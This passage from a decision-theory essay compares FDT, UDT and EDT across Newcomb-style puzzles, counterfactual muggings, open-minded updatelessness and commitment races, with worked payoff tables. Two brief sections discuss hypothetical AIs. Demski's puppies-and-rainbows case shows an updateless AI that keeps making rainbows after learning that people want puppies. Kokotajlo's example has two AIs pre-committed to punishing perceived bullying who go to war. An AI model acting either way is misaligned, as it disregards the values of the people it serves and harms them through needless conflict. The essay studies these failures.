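The comparison with extortion also raises an old problem about deterrence. In the comments on MacAskill's critique, one defender of taking Left points out that a country whose leaders always did what was best at the time would never retaliate after a nuclear attack, and so couldn't deter one. But many people who accept the value of deterrence still think it would be wrong to retaliate once deterrence has failed. An agent who takes Left is in much the same position as someone carrying out one of Gauthier's failed threats, since her policy was supposed to keep the bomb out of the box and didn't.

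### Less extreme numbers

Another commenter on the critique suspects that the numbers in Bomb distort people's judgement. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid them $100 and carried one chance in a trillion trillion of burning them to death, even though they take much greater risks every day. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate.

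Let e be the predictor's error rate and D the loss from taking Left when he has expected Right. A policy of always taking Left loses eD on average. A policy of paying only on seeing the bomb (or the fine) loses (1 − e) × $100, since the predictor occasionally leaves Left empty by mistake. Always taking Left is better if D is less than $100 × (1 − e)/e:

| Predictor's error rate | Always taking Left is better if the loss is below |
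|---|---|
| 1 in 10²⁴ | about $10²⁶ |
| 1 in a billion | about $100 billion |
| 1 in a million | about $100 million |
| 1% | $9,900 |
| 10% | $900 |
| 25% | $300 |

An FDT agent who values her life at $1,000,000 takes Right and lives if the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in the usual version of Newcomb's problem. She is willing to take Left and burn only if he errs less than about once in 10,000 cases.

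It also depends on her being just as sure of his accuracy. Suppose she assigns probability h to the predictor being a fraud who puts a bomb in Left for everyone. A policy of taking Left then loses at least hD, however accurate a genuine predictor would be. If she values her life at $1,000,000, she should take Right unless h is below about 1 in 10,000. It is hard to imagine how anyone could be that confident about a long-dead stranger. A commenter on the 2025 essay likewise concludes that even slight uncertainty about the set-up makes Left too dangerous. So in practice FDT would hardly ever recommend that a human being take the bomb. MacAskill can reply that his agent has no such doubts, and that a theory of rational choice should give the right answer for her too.

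Schwarz's blackmail case is just as sensitive to the predictor's error rate. If ruin is as bad for the victim as losing $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wants $1, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly expects fewer than about one in a million refusers to pay. If he makes that mistake with one in a thousand, the victim loses $1,000 on average by refusing and about $1 by paying, so FDT recommends paying.

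The conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't depend on extreme numbers. Suppose the predictor errs 5% of the time and the penalty in Left is a visible $1,000 fine. A policy of always taking Left loses $50 on average, while a policy of paying $100 to take Right whenever the fine is visible loses $95. An FDT agent who sees the fine therefore takes Left and loses $1,000 when she could have lost $100. This is less shocking than burning to death, and some people may find it acceptable as a result of following a good policy. But an act-level theorist objects to both outcomes for the same reason, and would tell her to take Right whenever the visible loss is above $100, whatever the error rate.

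### The leg

Bentham's Bulldog presents a case in which the agent suffers a terrible loss even though the predictor is much less accurate than the one in Bomb. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates the agent to predict whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg. He wakes her only if he predicts that she would, and his predictions are 99.9% accurate. Being awake is very good for her. Thirty years have now passed, and she must decide whether to cut off her leg.

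Let W be the value to her of being awake, and C the harm to her of losing the leg. A policy of cutting off the leg is worth 0.999 × (W − C), and a policy of keeping it is worth 0.001 × W. Cutting it off is the better policy as long as C is less than about 99.9% of W. It can still be the better policy with a less accurate predictor if she values being awake enough. C would have to be below two-thirds of W if the predictor were right 75% of the time, and below a third of W at 60%.

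Bentham's Bulldog considers it crazy for her to cut off the leg, because she is certain to be awake whatever she does. Some defenders of FDT object to the phrase "for no benefit" in cases like this, since her having the policy got her woken. He answers that when she acts, she knows the act itself will bring her nothing.

If she cuts off her leg, the predictor was right about her, and she has had thirty years of life because of the prediction. In this respect she is more like the hitchhiker than the agent in Bomb. Gauthier's test no longer distinguishes her from the hitchhiker either. If she had committed herself to the act before she fell asleep, she would be better off keeping the commitment than never having made it, so by this test she should cut off her leg. Someone who would pay the driver but keep the leg could still appeal to the hitchhiker's promise, since nobody asked her for the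 leg, but FDT doesn't take promises into account.

The thirty years make it harder to argue that she might be the simulation, because her whole life since waking would have to have taken place inside the predictor's model. They also make FDT's recommendation less certain than it looks. If he simulated all thirty years, including her reasoning today, the forecast depends on what she now decides, and she should cut. If he studied only her character before she woke, he might still be right 99.9% of the time, because people's characters are fairly stable. But then the forecast may not depend on what she now decides, as with the Newcomb agent who thinks of something new at noon, in which case an FDT agent can keep her leg.

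## The cost of not revising when something new is learned

The agent who finds a bomb in the Left box could have foreseen finding it, and her policy already assigned an act to that case. But people also learn things they never foresaw, or things that show their earlier beliefs were badly wrong. Whether sticking to a policy then harms the agent depends on what the policy already allows for.

A policy can take new information into account. Someone whose policy is to take an umbrella only if rain is forecast can check the forecast and act on it without revising the policy.

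### A day's work

Suppose a predictor pays an agent b = $1,000 today if he expects her to stay home tomorrow. There is a q = 10% chance that she will hear tomorrow morning of a day's work elsewhere that would earn her g = $5,000. If she commits to staying home, she gets b but gives up g with probability q, an average loss of qg, or $500.

She could instead adopt the policy of staying at home unless she hears of work. What this earns her depends on exactly what the predictor rewards:

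| The predictor pays if he expects her to stay at home | Always stay | Stay unless there is work |
|---|---|---|
| on a day without work | b = $1,000 | b + qg = $1,500 |
| tomorrow, having foreseen whether there will be work | b = $1,000 | (1 − q)b + qg = $1,400 |
| whether or not there is work | b = $1,000 | qg = $500 |

In the first row the flexible policy costs her nothing. In the second she loses the payment whenever there is work, but the work is worth more. She has to choose between the payment and the freedom to respond to the news only in the third row, where she should always stay at home if b is greater than qg. Always staying at home costs her $500 on average, entirely because she gives up $5,000 on each morning when she hears of work.

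An act-level agent would go out whenever there was work, so she would earn the amounts in the right-hand column. A policy-level agent can choose the better column in each row, so on average she never does worse if her estimates are right. If the chance of work is really 40%, always staying at home costs her $2,000 on average for a payment of $1,000. She could discover this over many days, and her policy could include an instruction to start going out if work turned up often enough. But she would include it only if she had thought such a high chance was possible.

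### Paying not to know

Economists usually hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off, because she can always ignore it and do what she would have done without it.

EDT agents are an exception when the boxes are clear. A blindfold would restore the original problem and raise an EDT agent's average payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. She would still buy it after the predictor had filled the boxes, just as she would still bind herself, so long as she hadn't looked. A CDT agent would pay nothing for it, because she takes both boxes with or without it.

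Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that an agent should expect to suffer from learning about her surroundings. They say an FDT agent never expects this, because she always acts as she would have committed herself to. If the boxes are clear, she would even pay up to $10 to see inside them, because in the rare cases where the predictor wrongly leaves the large box empty, she notices and takes the $1,000.

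In general, an agent who looks can still adopt any policy that was open to her when blindfolded, by doing the same thing whatever she sees. Her best policy with the information is therefore at least as good as her best policy without it. This assumes that others respond to what she would do and not to whether she has looked. If a predictor fined everyone who looked, an FDT agent would buy a blindfold too. The argument also assumes that she took into account everything she might see when she chose her policy.

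### Possibilities nobody had thought of

An agent can be uncertain whether something is true, or she can fail to think of it at all. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) examines the second case using Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

In their version, a predictor moves first, and Alice sees what he does before she responds. An ordinary predictor forecasts her response perfectly, and he drives straight only if he expects her to swerve. A crazy predictor drives straight no matter what. Alice gets 0 if she drives straight and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he drives straight, and −10 if they crash. Let p be her prior probability that he is crazy. If he swerves, she will drive straight, so only her response to his driving straight is in question:

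| If he drives straight, Alice will | Ordinary predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If p is above 1/10, she should adopt the policy of swerving. But suppose she has never considered that a predictor might be crazy. She adopts the policy of driving straight, confident that he will swerve, and then sees him coming straight at her.

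Macé and colleagues call her closed-minded if she carries on anyway. Now that she knows crazy predictors are possible, an open-minded agent asks what prior she *should* have had and follows the policy that is best under that prior. If she thinks she should have assigned the two kinds of predictor equal probability, she swerves.

Revising the prior in this way differs from ordinary updating. If Alice decides that p should have been 5%, driving straight averages −0.5 and is still the better policy, so she keeps going even though they are going to crash. An ordinary predictor would have foreseen her choice and swerved, so the driver ahead of her must be crazy. Being open-minded protects her from a prior that left something out, but she can still suffer the kind of loss that the agent in Bomb does.

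Revising also lets the ordinary predictor exploit Alice. If he knows that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy drivers, he can drive straight to make her think of them. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Macé and colleagues consider a rule that prevents this by having her ignore a new possibility whenever taking it into account would let someone exploit her. They find that no rule can always avoid exploitation and also always be best by the revised prior, and they prefer to accept some exploitation. That seems right in this example, because if p should have been 1/2, refusing to be exploited means averaging −5 instead of −1.

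Their proposal doesn't say how to work out the prior she should have had, which matters a great deal with the threshold at 10%. A popular suggestion is that someone who thinks of a new possibility should keep the probabilities of the old ones in the same proportions to one another, but this doesn't determine how much probability the new one should get.

### A prior that was wrong from the start

An agent who has considered every possibility may still have given some of them far too much weight. Abram Demski develops this problem in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) with a new version of the counterfactual mugging. The predictor asks the agent for $100 because his coin landed tails, and she pays. A week later he asks again because of the same toss, and he will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads and he had predicted that she would pay, he would have brought her $10,000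 every week instead.

A UDT agent never stops paying, because under her original prior each week's payment is worth $4,950, the same as the first. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once will feel foolish by the hundredth week, after spending $10,000 for the sake of a result that never happened.

In another of Demski's examples, the agent's prior gives her a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. She ends up on Earth, but if the lizards' rewards are large enough, she will refuse every counterfactual mugging there, however certain she becomes that she will never meet a lizard. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world she lives in, but a broad prior will include many strange possibilities like Lizard World.

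Demski suggests a rule called Eventual Learning. The agent still follows the best policy by an earlier set of beliefs, but those beliefs gradually catch up with what she has learned. If they lag a year behind, she will pay the predictor 52 times, $5,200 in total, and then stop. If he brings a newly tossed coin, she will pay for that one. The rule as stated doesn't specify how long the lag should be, and an agent with no lag would satisfy it without ever paying anyone, so Demski adds that the learning should be slow.

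An imaginary critic in the essay objects that such an agent is dynamically inconsistent, because in the first week she would want to bind herself to keep paying forever. The critic adds that an agent has to trust her own prior, since it is her best description of the world.

Demski answers with a case about designing an AI. Suppose we want it to follow UDT using the prior that human beings really have, but we have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. The AI will be able to find out which is correct. Even the critic wants it to find out and drop the other candidate, rather than compromise between them for ever. Demski argues that people are in a similar position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. This is a good reason not to treat the probabilities one happened to start with as final. It helps less with the coin, where the agent may be entirely happy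 with her prior of 50% and still not want to pay for ever.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) argues more broadly that UDT removes the usual remedy for a bad prior. Bayesians hold that an agent's beliefs should be consistent with one another and change consistently as evidence comes in. If her prior is reasonable, evidence will usually correct her mistaken beliefs. UDT takes the demand for consistency further by requiring all her later acts to fit her first beliefs, even if those were wrong. If they include beliefs about mathematics, the essay points out, she may follow a stupid strategy forever because of an early mathematical mistake.

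The essay adds that updateless decision theorists disagree about how far back the agent should go. If someone decided whether to create her by studying her design, she might have to act on commitments from before she existed, when she knew nothing except what pure reason could tell her. The essay's alternative is an EDT agent who commits to policies using everything she knows at the time. This works for any predictor she has a chance to prepare for. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent who could rewrite herself at the moment of her creation might commit to policies while she still knew almost nothing.

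### When thinking counts as learning

Martín Soto, who has studied updateless agents with Demski, argues that any agent must trade the benefits of learning against the benefits of being updateless. For example, knowing whether the trillionth digit of π is odd or even might be useful in many ways, but an agent who acts on that knowledge will refuse to pay a predictor who used the digit in place of a coin flip. If she knew exactly when the digit would matter, she could avoid this conflict by deciding to use it if a quiz host asked for it and to disregard it if a predictor wanted money. But she usually doesn't know what situations she will face or how a piece of knowledge might help her in them.

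Soto argues that an updateless agent only moves the problem if she learns everything first and then decides which parts to use. If what she has learned affects how she decides, she has already lost the benefit of being updateless, and otherwise she isn't using it.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise this picture of an agent afraid of information. On his view, an updateless agent learns by responding to each new fact as her past self would have wanted. She never needs to stay ignorant, unless someone sets out to punish her for knowing. Soto accepted that description but said the difficulty remains, because the past self has to decide which facts should affect which acts, and past selves with different priors will decide differently.

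Yudkowsky's reply shows that information does no harm when judged by the agent's prior, as with the blindfold. Soto asks whether the agent should keep judging by that prior, and an argument that assumes the prior is the right standard can't answer this. Soto compares an updateless agent to a gambler who maximises average winnings by staking everything on each favourable bet. The average may be excellent, but most of it comes from a few very lucky outcomes, and the gambler usually goes broke.

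### Choosing the policy too early or too late

An agent who works out her policy by thinking can't have one before she starts to think. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) suggests that she choose it after a little thinking, using a *logical inductor*, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. She runs the inductor to an early stage, f(n), and uses its rough probabilities to choose a policy. The policy specifies how she will act on the much better probabilities she will have at a later stage, n. For example, f(n) could be the logarithm of n. If n is a million, its natural logarithm is about 14, so she chooses her policy at roughly the fourteenth stage and applies it at the millionth.

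Suppose a predictor uses a digit of π as the coin in a counterfactual mugging, and an agent chooses her policy at stage f(n). If the digit is too hard to compute by then, she is still uncertain about it and decides to pay. If she could already have computed it, her decision depends on what the digit is. Choosing her policy earlier would let her benefit from muggings with easier digits, but she would be choosing it with worse beliefs.

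Timing also matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has so much more computing power than the predictor that she can simulate him and find out what he put in the box. He can follow only the beginning of her reasoning. If she settles on one-boxing early, he sees this and fills the box. If she decides only after her reasoning has gone beyond what he can follow, her choice can no longer reassure him, and she loses the benefit of being predictable.

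Demski calls the method a "dirty hack" because it doesn't determine the right f. In the comments, Stuart Armstrong asks whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide then how to respond. Demski answers that its first beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise one. Richard Ngo suggests adding another stage, in which early beliefs determine how to use slightly later ones to choose the policy. Soto replies that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but also leave more decisions to a very early and ignorant version of the agent. Soto thinks there can be no general solution, because learning too little and learning too much are opposite ends of one scale, and where to stop depends on the agent's world.

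In one problem, stopping early doesn't help for long. A troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of her occasional random experiments. Crossing for any other reason is safe and worth 10 to her, while staying put is worth 5. Demski sketches a proof that if f keeps growing, however slowly, she will eventually convince herself that crossing is a mistake and will cross only as an experiment.

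### Updating on some things only

Another approach is to update on some kinds of knowledge and not on others. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski still thinks it is worth being updateless about observations, but doubts that it makes sense to be updateless about conclusions the agent reaches by reasoning. An agent who followed this division would pay a predictor who had tossed a coin but refuse one who had used a digit of π. She would have no reason to avoid thinking, and she would not have to keep acting on her mathematical mistakes. Demski is uncomfortable with treating the two kinds of knowledge differently and suspects that there is no clean line between them. Soto agrees about the line, and adds that other agents may not give up the advantages of ignoring some of their own calculations.

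*Geometric UDT* (2025) contains Demski's most concrete proposal, which concerns an AI that has to learn what people value. The AI's designers assign a 50% probability to people wanting puppies and 50% to their wanting rainbows. The AI will find out which within seconds of starting. If people want rainbows, filling the world with rainbows is worth 100. If they want puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90. Whichever one people don't want is worth nothing.

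A UDT agent in this position should simply make whatever people turn out to want. But suppose that people who want rainbows also care about how many rainbows there would have been in the other branch, where people want puppies, and that people who want puppies care about both branches too. The averages then change:

| Policy | People care about their own branch | People care about both branches |
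|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to want | 95 | 95 |

In the right-hand column, UDT recommends always making rainbows, because they are slightly cheaper to provide. The AI would keep making them even after learning for certain that people want puppies.

Demski suggests treating the two hypotheses about what people value as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the AI does what an ordinary updating agent would do. It departs from this only when doing so benefits both, and it picks the departure that maximizes the product of their gains. With puppies and rainbows, neither side can gain without the other losing, so the AI makes what people turn out to want. This scores 5 lower by the original prior, but it guarantees that the AI won't ignore the truth about what people want.

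A commenter objects that if people care equally about both branches, always making rainbows is the right answer. Demski replies that the commenter is right if the 50% means that people's values are an even mixture of the two. But if it means that people have one definite set of values and the designers don't know which, always making rainbows risks an avoidable disaster. Demski points out another weakness of the proposal, which is that if any two hypotheses about people's values are exactly opposed, no change can benefit both, so the AI can't make any deal, even one that would be better under every other hypothesis.

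### Commitment races

The examples so far have mostly had one agent and a predictor with no plans of its own. When two agents are trying to influence each other, learning can be a disadvantage. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from the familiar observation that the first driver to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins at Chicken. The other driver sees that she can't swerve, so he has to swerve to avoid a crash.

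Suppose each driver can either commit herself to driving straight or wait and respond to what the other does. Each cell gives the row driver's payoff first:

| | Other commits | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | −10, −10 | 1, −1 |
| Waits | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If a driver thinks the other driver will commit with probability r, committing is worth 1 − 11r to her and waiting is worth −r, so committing is better if r is below 10%. If both drivers put r at 5%, each expects to gain 0.45 by committing, so both commit and each loses 10. They would have lost nothing if they had both waited.

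A driver who finds out that the other has already committed to going straight does best to swerve. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit before finding out what the other has done. Kokotajlo stresses that going first is not a matter of clock time, because a driver can discover a commitment either by watching the other driver or by working out what he is likely to do. Even thinking carefully about him may therefore lose her the chance to go first. Each driver weighs this risk against the benefits of knowing more, and commits sooner than would be best for them both.

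Learning about a commitment doesn't force an updateless agent to give in to it. A driver could adopt the policy of driving straight with probability s even when her opponent has committed to driving straight. His expected payoff from committing is then 1 − 11s, which is negative if s is above about 9%, so he has no reason to commit if he can predict her policy. But the policy deters him only if he considers it before he commits, and he may try to deter her in the same way. Demski describes UDT agents as wanting the option of moving first in every game. Two of them would therefore compete to make "the most uninformed decision".

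Good intentions are not enough either. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that commit themselves early on to punishing anyone who bullies them. They have adopted slightly different formulas for a fair division, and each regards any demand above its own formula as bullying. When they meet years later, each finds the other's demands outrageous, and they go to war. (Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless on first hearing of the idea, and was later glad to have had no means of making the commitment stick.)

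Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a serious problem, and Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to find a way around it. Soto is less hopeful, because the difficulty grows with the agents' abilities. Getting better at Go makes it easier for a program to beat a human, but not a copy of itself. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) originally proposed that each agent avoid simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now suggests only that the method might stop a small clash between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

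### Rules and discretion

Economists have studied a similar trade-off in government policy since Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published *Rules Rather than Discretion* in 1977. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. Nobody would build there if the government were certain never to put up flood defences. But once the houses are standing, its best option is to protect them. People foresee this and build, so the government ends up paying for the defences. The hitchhiker is in much the same position. She is left in the desert because the driver foresees that she will have no reason to pay once she reaches the cash machine.

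A strict rule against flood defences has a drawback too, since it would still apply if the river changed course and threatened an old town. The government could write an exception for this in advance, but not for something that nobody had imagined or that outsiders couldn't check.

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos examine how strict a rule should be for someone who expects to be tempted to spend too much, but who will also learn later how badly she needs the money. No rule can refer directly to her need, because only she will know it. They prove that the best rule always includes a minimum amount of saving, and they work out when that minimum is the only restriction required, so that she can choose any amount above it.

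Suppose her need has only two possible levels, and spending is k times as valuable to her when her need is high. Let β be the weight she gives the future when she is tempted, as a fraction of the weight she gives it beforehand. She should leave herself free to spend more when her need is high if β is greater than 1/k. If k is 1.5, for example, β has to be above two-thirds. If stronger temptation pushes β below that threshold, she does better to fix one amount in advance, even though it will sometimes be the wrong one.

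The hitchhiker isn't tempted in this sense, and flexibility hurts her only because the driver can foresee how she will use it. The closest parallel is the agent who might hear of a day's work. If the predictor pays only people who would stay at home regardless, and qg is greater than b, she should keep her freedom to go out. Both conditions favour discretion when the news is likely to matter a great deal, and an agent can apply either only if she can estimate in advance how much it will matter.
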